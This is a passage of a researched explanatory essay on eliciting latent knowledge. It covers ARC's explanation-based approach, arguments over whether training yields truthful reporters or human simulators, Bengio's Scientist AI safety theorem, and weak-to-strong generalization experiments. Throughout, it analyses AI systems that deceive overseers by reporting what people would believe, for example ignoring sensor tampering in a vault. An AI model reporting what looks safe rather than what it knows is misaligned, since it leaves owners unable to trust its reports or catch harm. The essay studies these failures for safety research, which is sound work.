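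Random networks are the easy case for this method because their values stay close to a bell-shaped distribution, so the method needs to track only the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, and an explanation would have to identify them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC reported progress on trained two-layer networks in 2025, but its researcher Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure.

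ARC also expects to have to watch training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. In the worst case, a network's weights could be scrambled like this, and inspecting the finished network would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as it forms. But then the method might not work for a company that wants to keep using a model it has already trained.

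Real data is also harder to handle. The experiments drew their inputs from a known bell-shaped distribution, while a chatbot's inputs come from people. Winer thinks developers can learn about those inputs by sampling them, because nature, unlike the model, hasn't been optimized to look good to developers. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

Even a perfect estimator would leave much of ELK unsolved. ARC's current plan is to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low. This requires a catastrophe detector. If the detector can't distinguish a fake diamond from a real one, the estimator will correctly show that the detector almost never sounds the alarm, and the owner will know no more than before.

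Mechanistic anomaly detection could fill this gap by identifying cases that look good for the wrong reasons. Researchers can try simpler detectors, including on benchmarks where some sensor readings are fake, without waiting for ARC's theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks tested. At ARC, Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says work on it has mostly stopped for now. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but he writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture".

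## Arguments that training favors truthful reporters

If ordinary training produced the direct translator, a theory of explanation would be unnecessary. Even if the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, training might still favor the translator because of inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem for error-free labels does not rule this out.

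In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano imagines training an AI to make money for its owner and also to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. He hopes that if the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner can learn about the merger. If it expects the merger because it inferred that executives have been in talks, the owner should be able to learn about the talks too. This could work if there is a simple way to translate the AI's model of the world into words, because honest answering would then be natural to learn. But predicting what a person would answer is also natural to learn, especially for an AI whose task already involves predicting people.

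After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some strategy that makes capable models generalize honestly. That was one reason he wanted to look for cases where honest generalization seems hard. He also doubted that changing the loss function would be enough. A model could learn to produce whatever the developers reward, and it would then answer badly wherever people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

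### Whether translation is shorter than simulation

The simplest argument for the translator is that it may be simpler to specify than a model of how people reason. ARC replied that the translation gets longer as the predictor grows. Another reply, which doesn't depend on the predictor's size, is that a language model that predicts human writing already contains a model of humans, so a simulator can use that model and may need almost nothing more to be specified.

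The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, examines this reply in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He assumes that both reporters use the same world model *W* and draw conclusions from it in the same way. The translator *T* converts the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer and converts it back. The simulator *S* treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a conclusion of the form "the human answers *a* to this string". It doesn't have to interpret the question at all. If *K* is the number of bits needed to specify something, the total lengths are

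*K*(*W*) + *K*(*T* given *W*) for the translator, and *K*(*W*) + *K*(*S* given *W*) for the simulator.

The first term is the same for the translator and the simulator, so only what each adds to it matters. The translator has to add a dictionary between the internal language and English, while the simulator adds little more than a pointer to the human.

But the translator can also use the model of humans. People know what words mean, so a world model that includes people should contain a lot of information about language. Hubinger thinks it very plausible that this makes up the whole difference, but he describes two cases in which it wouldn't. The predictor might model people as collections of neurons, with no convenient place to look up the meaning of a word. Or it might model how people interpret language, including their mistakes. The shortest translator would then copy those mistakes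 and answer just as the simulator does.

Even if the borrowing works, it produces only a tie. Christiano had tried to guarantee at least that much by changing the training process. In his illustration, the simulator takes 1,000 bits and the translator 10,000, on top of a world model of *N* bits. Training first specifies both reporters and leaves out the part of the world model that describes people. It then fills in that part, accepting only versions in which the two reporters agree on the training questions. If just one candidate in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ uses language correctly, the requirement to agree supplies 10,000 bits of the human model for free. The total is

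*N* + 1,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 = *N* + 1,000,

the same as for the simulator alone. Christiano wanted to break the tie by adding questions that an ordinary labeler gets wrong and a more careful process gets right.

Hubinger found that a dishonest model could save bits in the same way. It could require its world model to predict one part of each training example from the rest, instead of requiring reporters to agree. That condition may determine most of the world model, including most of what it contains about language. An honest model could impose both conditions, but requiring agreement would then save few additional bits, because the prediction condition already supplies the same information.

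Requiring agreement on every possible input, not just the training data, might prevent this. But the requirement then has to exempt questions that people couldn't understand, so a model can easily satisfy it by representing a human who understands nothing. Hubinger considered this basically fatal to that version of the proposal.

Christiano and colleagues later gave less attention to the possibility that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of humans. If developers prevented this reuse, a human simulator built from scratch could still be shorter than the translator when the predictor is large. The group also doubted that sharing parts with the predictor would make the reporter more honest, and expected at best to return to the case where the predictor contains no model of humans.

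### Whether reuse makes translation faster

The translator may also be faster, because it can reuse the predictor's work. ARC again objected that a larger predictor takes longer to read. Defenders can answer that neither the predictor nor a simulated person reasons perfectly in any finite case, so accuracy depends on how much computation goes into an answer. The larger the predictor, the more computation the translator may be able to reuse.

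This affects the outcome only if training favors fast reporters, and the effect depends on how strongly it favors them. Suppose training minimizes a reporter's length plus a penalty for each step it takes to answer a question. A third candidate is a lookup table, which stores only the training answers.

| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per question | Total at 0.01 bits per step | Total at 1 bit per step | Total at 100 bits per step |
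|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | **20,000** | 1,010,000 | 100,010,000 |
| Translator | 60,000 | 100,000 | 61,000 | **160,000** | 10,060,000 |
| Lookup table | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | **1,001,000** |

Training selects the translator only when the penalty on computation is between about 0.06 and 9 bits per step. Below that range it selects the simulator, and above that range it selects the table, which is useless on new questions. The developers would have to find the right range without being able to tell a translator from a simulator by their training answers. If the predictor grew tenfold and the translator had to read ten times as much, the translator would be as slow as the simulator and still be a longer program, so no penalty would lead training to select it.

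Pressure for speed can also make a system generalize worse. Suppose the task is to model balls bouncing in a box, and the balls in the training data mostly hit their close neighbors. The fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbors, and it fails once the balls start to mix. A shorter program that checks every pair is slower but keeps working. The same could happen to a reporter, so developers can't just increase the pressure for speed until training produces an honest one.

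### Whether the truth stands out

The predictor may represent some things so prominently that a reporter learns to read them early in training. If one of these is whether the diamond is in the vault, the reporter might learn to read it before it learns anything about people. Christiano and colleagues thought at first sight that directly translating the predictor's understanding might well be the most natural way to answer questions.

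A network could represent what people believe as prominently as what is true. Christiano and colleagues mention that someone searching a network for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one for "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that the neuron's connections to other neurons could show which of the two it represents. For example, a neuron for the belief should respond to whatever blocks the person's view, even when the diamond hasn't moved. This works best when a single neuron holds the answer. In the hard cases for ELK, the answer is a complicated function of the whole network, and a reporter can more easily fake the structure that people are looking for.

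The salience argument also depends on what the predictor has to predict, and it is stronger for the SmartVault's predictor than for a chatbot. In the SmartVault, the diamond affects the footage in nearly every episode, while the owner's opinion about it rarely does. A language model predicts what people write, which depends on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Their beliefs about everyday matters are mostly true, so representing the truth is useful for predicting text too. But when people are mistaken, their beliefs are usually the better guide to what they write.

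Labels in ordinary language give the simulator another advantage, because there are usually many honest ways to answer a question. To match a person's exact wording, even a truthful reporter must predict what that person would say. Christiano and colleagues would remove this advantage by comparing each answer with an alternative and penalizing it only if it is unambiguously worse, so a reporter could answer honestly in unusual words without being penalized.

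### What research on simplicity bias supports

Neural networks tend to favor simple functions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which gradient descent fits simpler functions earlier in training, and a finding by Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) that a network's possible parameter settings produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. It uses these findings to state a recent version of the hope, which is that human feedback may come so close to rewarding the intended behavior that the simplest way to fit it is to adopt that behavior and ignore the labelers' mistakes. Experiments in which strong models learn from weaker models' labels provide some support for this.

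The same paper also counters that some mistakes are systematic, and a simple rule can reproduce them. If labelers reward answers that agree with them, "agree with the user" is a short rule that fits a lot of the feedback, so a preference for simplicity makes the problem worse.

The preference for simple functions also varies with the network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn from noisy data, describes networks designed to favor complex functions. It also cites research finding that Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, prefer simplicity so strongly that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which Transformers fail to learn, and its own experiments support this finding. A strong simplicity bias therefore does not guarantee that a network will ignore bad labels and find the right rule.

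Researchers don't have a single measure of simplicity either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists several existing measures, including how straight a network's boundaries between classes are, and proposes another based on frequency. These measures describe the function a network computes, and they may not match how simple the idea behind that function seems to a person.

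The rule "answer yes if an odd number of these ten switches are on" fits in one line, but flipping any one switch changes the answer, and such rules can be very hard to learn by gradient descent. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), also cited in *Sometimes less is more*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer, with guarantees of failure that grow exponentially in the number of switches. Daniely and Malach had shown in 2020 that networks can learn such rules if some combinations of switches are more common than others, so the difficulty depends on the data as well as the rule.

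The number of bits a reporter would take inside a particular network depends on what the predictor already represents and how easily the reporter can reach it. We can't infer that number from the instructions "report what you believe" and "predict what the person would say", which are both short in English. Evidence that networks prefer simple functions therefore supports the truthful reporter only together with evidence that truthful reporting is simple for the network in question.

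### What predictable errors cost

The amount of data can change which solution is simplest overall. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compressing the data into a description of the rule and a description of whatever the rule fails to predict. With little data, a crude shortcut gives the shortest total description. A more complex rule gives a shorter total once the bits it saves on the data exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. As the amount of data grew on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

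The same accounting gives a price for labeling errors. Suppose that each extra bit in a reporter's description halves its probability before training, so a reporter of length *L* starts with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. There are 10,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 1% are wrong, and the simulator predicts every error. The translator is right about the world, so it has to treat the wrong labels as noise. Describing which labels are wrong takes

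10,000 × [0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99)] ≈ 10,000 × 0.0808 ≈ 808 bits.

The expression in brackets is called the binary entropy of 0.01. The simulator doesn't need these 808 bits, so the translator is more probable only if its own description is more than 808 bits shorter than the simulator's. If the two descriptions are equally long, the odds against the translator are 2⁸⁰⁸ to 1, or about 10²⁴³ to 1.

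The number of bits by which the translator has to be shorter depends on the number of labels and the error rate:

| Labels | 0.01% wrong | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 11 | 81 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 114 | 808 | 2,864 |
| 100,000 | 147 | 1,141 | 8,079 | 28,640 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,473 | 11,408 | 80,793 | 286,397 |

Ten times as many labels make the threshold ten times as high, so more data of the same quality hurts the translator. If the translator is 5,000 bits shorter than the simulator and 1% of the labels are wrong, it remains more probable until there are about 62,000 labels, after which the simulator is more probable. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the threshold only about sevenfold, because each error takes more bits to specify when errors are rare.

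The calculation counts only errors that the simulator can predict. If half of the 100 errors were random slips, the simulator would need about 454 bits to encode those, and the translator's disadvantage would fall to about 354 bits. A mostly honest reporter that learned the errors as exceptions could have an even smaller disadvantage. If all 100 errors came from one trick that labelers always miss, and the trick took 100 bits to describe, the exception would add 100 bits instead of 808.

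Labeling errors matter most where salience works best, because when the truth and people's beliefs are both easy to find in the predictor, it takes fewer errors to decide between reporting one and reporting the other. Suppose the predictor has a million features, one of which represents the truth about the diamond and another what people believe about it. A reporter can specify either with about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so the two reporters are equally long. Three predictable errors in 10,000 labels would then put the translator about 39 bits behind.

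Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful about reducing labeling errors. They suggested training an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be wrong, and using only the labels people remain confident in. They thought an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with realistic care. One predictable error in a billion labels would put the translator at a disadvantage of about 31 bits, which it could offset by being modestly shorter than the simulator. They also suggested looking for labels with an unusually large influence on the answers to questions where the translator and simulator would disagree. If a few labels are enough to turn an honest reporter into a simulator, developers may be able to find them and recheck or discard them.

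These remedies help most if training already favors the translator when the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues thought this bias would put developers in a very good position, because removing a small number of bad labels could then be enough. They thought getting the bias was more likely to be the fundamental obstacle. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable errors makes no exception for such a bias, because it covers only agents with the best possible score.

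### A likelihood for one training process

Suppose that, with all these factors counted, the translator is 20 bits shorter than the simulator. Training would then favor the translator by about a million to one, but only if each extra bit halves a solution's probability. Gradient descent follows that rule approximately at best. The odds also apply to only one predictor and one set of labels. If the next predictor stores its concepts in a way that makes translation 1,000 bits longer, training would strongly favor the simulator. To meet ARC's standard, the translator would have to be favored for every predictor training might produce. The Scientist AI proposal, associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims for a more general conclusion with an argument about the volume of possible solutions that are dishonest.

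Showing that training is likely to produce an honest reporter can still help someone who has to deploy a system. Christiano and colleagues said that if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. If five reporters each had an independent 50% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was honest would be about 97%. But the reporters would share a predictor and probably many of the labelers' blind spots. If whatever made one of them a simulator made all of them simulators, the chance would still be 50%, the same as with one reporter.

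## The Scientist AI proposal and what its safety argument assumes

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to make honesty the best solution to the training problem, so that developers don't have to hope training happens to favor it. His Scientist AI would be a single model, called a predictor, trained from the start to estimate how probable statements are, with no separate reporter. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that making a system honest this way requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

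### One sentence, two questions

The processing step, called *contextualization*, turns every record in the training data into a true statement. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven theorems go in as plain facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that someone said something, with the source and date.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a claim from the Flat Earth Society's website: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." The system would handle it as follows:

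1. **Record the claim.** The data say that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true whatever the Earth is doing.
2. **Propose explanations.** A second model, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that could account for the record. One of them must be the claim itself, written as a plain fact. Another might be about what the society's members believe.
3. **Assign probabilities.** The predictor estimates how probable each explanation is, and training adjusts the estimates to fit the rest of the data.
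4. **Answer questions.** A user can ask whether the Earth is accelerating upward, or whether the society would say so. The questions have different forms, so they can have different answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and that the society would publish it with 90% probability whether or not it was true. Its publication is then no evidence either way, so the claim stays at 50%. If other measurements are a million times likelier when the claim is false, its probability falls to about one in a million, but the probability that the society would publish it is still 90%. Ordinary training on web text teaches a model only what people would say.

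The ideal answer is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a broad starting distribution *P*₀ and a dataset *D*ₙ of *n* records:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

The predictor *Q* approximates this. Bengio and colleagues call *Q* honest if it aims at *P*ₙ and its answers don't depend on any preference about their effects. Friedl and colleagues instead judge honesty by comparing an answer with the agent's own beliefs. The difference matters for ELK because a network could represent the empty pedestal in its hidden layers, never report it, and still satisfy Bengio and colleagues' formal conditions.

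### Withheld knowledge and confident answers

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claims something weaker than a solution to ELK. He treats the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown, depending on whether their probability is near 1, near 0 or in between. It may answer "unknown" even when it knows the answer. But he claims that, with enough data and computation, people can trust it when it answers "true" or "false".

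That would be enough to protect the diamond. The owner could reject every plan unless the predictor confidently predicted that the diamond would be safe, though this might mean rejecting many good plans. Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio would ask about its probability instead. A statement such as "The probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95" is already true or false, given the starting distribution and the data.

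He expects the predictor to learn from its verified examples which statements follow from others. At worst, it would confirm only what people would say can be deduced. This is less reassuring in the vault than in mathematics, where anything people can actually prove is true. In the vault, a predictor that had learned to report what people would conclude from perfect footage would be confidently wrong.

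Bengio and colleagues prove a formal version of the claim. They show that one kind of failure, in which *Q* gives a statement a probability above 95% when *P*ₙ gives it less than 90%, becomes vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof assumes that *Q* converges to *P*ₙ on nearly all the questions asked in deployment. Any such failure requires the two to differ by more than 5 percentage points, so the result mostly restates the assumption. Rare failures also still matter if something searches for them, as the SmartVault does when it looks for plans that score well, and the argument doesn't cover such adversarial questions.

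### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training might produce a dangerous predictor before it gets close to *P*ₙ. The main safety theorem concerns this risk and assumes that a *guardrail* screens the predictor's answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. The system compares the risk of harm with the risk of not answering, and withholds the answer.

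Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if its answers would raise the risk of some designated harm too far even with the guardrail in place. They measure risk in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), compare it with never answering at all, and use *P*ₙ to calculate it. They then sort predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training,

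probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof just adds up the bands, and the paper acknowledges that the theorem is "algebraic" once such a *C* exists. It also acknowledges that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice, so the safety case depends on the paper's reasons for thinking that both are small.

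### The argument from volume

Bengio uses the game of Go to illustrate why *R* should be small. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. He infers that predictors that can reliably pursue a difficult goal make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors, so training is very unlikely to find one by accident.

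Bengio and colleagues give a similar calculation for a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. In their example, severely harming 100 users requires the predictor to approve 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the number is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

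Without independence, though, the share could be vastly larger. A human simulator that approves whatever a person would approve makes all of that person's mistakes by following one rule. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to specify and each bit halves its probability, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is still tiny but about 10¹⁹⁶⁹⁹ times as large as the independent estimate. Accurate predictors are exponentially rare too, and training is supposed to find those. The risk therefore depends on whether anything in training also leads toward the dangerous ones, which *C* measures.

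The main reason to expect a small *C* is *consequence-invariance*, the requirement that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training a predictor only to fit a fixed set of records does not reward it for making its predictions come true.

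Bengio and colleagues shuffle future events in ways that leave *P*₀ unchanged, and require training to treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike. In one example, forecasts push a number up or down in a set-up that is symmetric around zero. A predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the number toward +5 from every side, because it would have to steer equally toward −5, but it could still steer toward zero. How much protection this gives depends on how many symmetries exist and whether the system's language can express them.

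Consequence-invariance removes an incentive for a predictor to manipulate people, but it doesn't rule out a human simulator, because a predictor can simulate human judgments without having a goal. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss. Errors about things nobody checks could easily be of this kind.

### The assumptions

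Formally, the theorem assumes only that *C* is finite and that training never reaches predictors that were impossible at the start. The wider argument for a safe and accurate system assumes much more.

| Area | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Everything recorded as a fact is true | Someone fooled the instrument or the checker |
| Data | The records eventually reveal what observation can reveal about how the world works, and nobody has selected them to cause harm | Important cases never appear |
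| Model of the world | *P*₀ is neutral, and some causal model the system can express is correct | The starting distribution favors a bad explanation |
| Model of the world | Future events follow mechanisms already at work in the past | A plan works by an unfamiliar mechanism |
| Meaning | Facts explain the data better than talk alone, and statements keep their intended meanings | "Safe" comes to mean "looks safe to people" |
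| Training | The loss is zero only at *P*ₙ, and questions about harm get enough weight | The loss developers can compute also accepts other answers |
| Training | No reward depends on the consequences of answers | Developers choose between models by how well deployment went |
| Training | Dangerous predictors are rare in every band and stay rare | One simple rule produces many harmful errors |
| Approximation | *Q* gets close to *P*ₙ on the questions people ask | Computation runs out on the hard questions |
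| Deployment | *P*ₙ would be safe behind the guardrail, and explicit, audited rules govern the surrounding code | Many small risks add up |

### What fixes the meaning of an unverified statement

Even if training reaches *P*ₙ exactly, a breaker can question what the statement "The diamond is in the vault" refers to. In Bayes' rule, the statement is only the name of a yes-or-no variable. Verified records give the variable's value in cases that people have checked, and in all those cases it agrees with "the best available checks would find the diamond in the vault". When tampering defeats every check, the second statement can be true while the first is false.

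Bengio and colleagues reply that the rest of the data anchors a variable's meaning. The same words have to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases, contradictions and claims by many authors. A variable with a distorted meaning would take extra bits to describe and would fail to fit some of the data. They also argue that facts usually cause beliefs, so a single fact can explain what many people write.

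This argument is good against arbitrary meanings but weaker against reading statements as being about the results of checks. That reading holds across translations and keeps most contradictory statements contradictory. The results of checks also influence what people write more directly than the facts do. It is an open question whether this reading takes more bits to specify than the one about facts, and the same question about simplicity arises for ARC's reporter.

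When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the system's statements would drift. He suggested testing whether the statements mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. But a language model trained on human text might misread them in the same way a person would.

A Bayesian predictor has an advantage over a reporter that has settled on one reading, because it can remain uncertain between them. Suppose the statement "the diamond is there" is 1% likely to be true on the intended reading and 99% likely on the reading about checks. With equal weight on each, the predictor answers 50%, and the owner rejects the plan. If the intended reading takes 20 more bits to specify, it gets only about a millionth of the weight, and the answer is almost 99%. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor won't confidently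 exclude the intended reading unless the data rule it out, but the breaker disputes this assumption.

### Errors in marking facts

The posterior *P*ₙ gives every recorded fact a probability of 1. Suppose a thief rigs the camera, and the pipeline records "The diamond was in the vault at noon" as a measurement. No later evidence can lower that statement's probability. If the diamond turns up for sale that afternoon, *P*ₙ can only give weight to explanations in which it was in the vault at noon. It would have been safe to record "The camera recorded this image at noon" instead.

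If the pipeline often makes this mistake, *P*ₙ will treat rigged cameras as evidence that the diamonds are safe, and better training will only reproduce the error more accurately. Bengio and colleagues expect marking errors to be rare, and recommend checks on the data and more abstention.

The Scientist AI proposal's own example shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a factual observation. Its definition includes only measurements, computations and proven statements, yet it gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact. A stricter pipeline would make fewer errors, but it would also leave fewer facts about diamonds themselves, rather than images of diamonds, to anchor the meaning of "diamond".

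### When training falls short of the ideal

Nobody can compute *P*ₙ exactly for a system this large, so Bengio and colleagues suggest a safety margin. For example, if *Q* is within 0.02 of *P*ₙ and the owner wants the risk below 0.05, they should require *Q* to be below 0.03. This works only if someone knows how large the error can be, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

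The error may also be biased toward human opinion. Suppose that working out what happened behind the photograph takes far more computation than predicting what people would say about it. A network with limited computation might then use the human opinion as its estimate of the truth. Many such errors could share this cause, in which case the calculation for independent mistakes wouldn't apply.

The Explainer is meant to expose errors like this. It outputs reasons in ordinary language, *Q* assigns each a probability, and training penalizes reasons that don't fit together. Bengio and colleagues expect this to reveal whatever the model can put into words, but they accept that other knowledge could stay hidden, so they describe ELK as only partly mitigated. The Explainer can miss the kind of knowledge involved in ARC's hardest case, a predictor whose concepts people can't understand.

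### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. They cite Bengio and his team's 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, rather than the later safety argument. Their paper and the safety argument, both from 2026, have compatible assumptions and share an author, Francis Rhys Ward.

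Theorem 5.2 concerns training that favors neither an honest agent nor an evaluation simulator. Bengio and colleagues rule out such a tie by assuming that only *P*ₙ has zero loss, even on questions nobody has checked. This assumption is coherent, since the loss could depend on *P*₀ and on how well the answers fit together, as well as on verified facts. But developers would need a loss they can compute that penalizes the simulator even where every human check fails. The 2026 paper states this requirement but does not fully specify such a loss.

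The tie can also return before training is complete, when an honest but imprecise predictor and a partial simulator have the same positive loss. Friedl and colleagues would then say that training may produce the simulator, Bengio and colleagues would say that it rarely produces a dangerous one, and both can be right.

A unique best solution also does not help if its statements have the wrong meaning, because the best solution could then be the simulator. Friedl and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that each question refers to a variable the agent and the developers share. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that training on language will establish the shared meaning.

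### Criticism and proposed tests

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post, argues that the proposal neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also predicts that the method will fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and questions whether a system could predict the world without modeling itself.

The 2026 version lets the predictor model the effects of its own answers. For example, it can look for a price forecast that would still be right after traders had heard it. But the effects of its answers can't influence the same training run. Bengio and colleagues would put agency in surrounding code that people can audit, and the predictor would check proposed actions.

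That leaves the safety of the combined system unproven. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the formal argument, limits its case to hidden goals in the predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and more capable agents built on top of the predictor. A SmartVault that used the predictor to choose its actions would be one of those agents.

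Bengio and colleagues propose several experiments in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* but report none. Testers could ask about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, then paraphrase and translate the questions and ask again. They could also fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data, although the intended system wouldn't start from one. To test *R*, they could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

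For ELK, the most informative questions would be ones where the testers know the right answer but every check described in the training data supports a wrong one, because a human simulator could pass easier tests.

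## Experiments on how training generalizes beyond checked answers

Researchers can approximate such a test by training a model on answers from a supervisor whose mistakes they already know. They then score the model against true answers that they withheld from training. A model that repeats the supervisor's mistakes behaves like a simulator, while one that is right where the supervisor was wrong behaves more like the direct translator.

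### Weak teachers and strong students

OpenAI ran the first large experiment of this kind, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

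They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student could score 90% with true labels. If the student scores 75%, it has recovered half of the gap. A student that perfectly simulated the teacher would score 60% and recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
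|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
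| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the replies, without the ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The technique that rewards confidence adds a loss term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. It worked very well on most language benchmarks, but no technique worked on every task. Ordinary training did worst at predicting which replies people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

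The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right, but these students often agreed more. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that too much training makes a strong model overfit weak labels. Burns and colleagues expect that ordinary training on unlimited data would lead the student to imitate its teacher perfectly.

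Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is the result most favorable to the direct translator, but it is also one of the least likely to hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suspect that it arose because language models find it hard to learn the mistakes of other language models. Human mistakes could be much easier to learn for a model trained on human writing.

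They also found that a student's internal activations could improve as a source of truth while it learned from flawed labels. A probe trained on true labels was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on true labels. Training the probe still requires true labels.

Later research has gone beyond this study by dropping the weak labels altogether or by automating the search for better techniques. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic took the second approach, using a small Qwen model from Alibaba to teach a larger one. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two Anthropic researchers worked for seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Instances of Anthropic's model Claude then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

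The instances had access to an evaluation server, and calculating this score requires knowing how the student would do with true labels. An owner who couldn't check the vault couldn't run the same search. The improvement also vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The other obvious approach is to train only on questions with reliable labels. This was the first strategy ARC's breaker defeated, and machine-learning researchers study it as *easy-to-hard generalization*.

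Training generalizes quite well to cases that differ only slightly from the training cases. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler cases in its set. Every training method except plain fine-tuning on examples also improved performance on the harder cases, though accuracy still fell as the cases got more complex. When the same procedures were tested in a different representation, training gave almost no benefit or made performance worse.

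*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how models performed on them. Training helped less the further apart the training and test levels were, whether it went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues also say in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that training on easy data doesn't work very well when the hard data are different enough.

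These results are weak evidence about which kind of reporter the training produces. A model may fail on a hard planning problem because it can't solve it, in which case it has no latent knowledge to report. When it succeeds, the labelers might have got the problem right too, in which case a reporter that simulates them would also have succeeded.

### Labels without a supervisor

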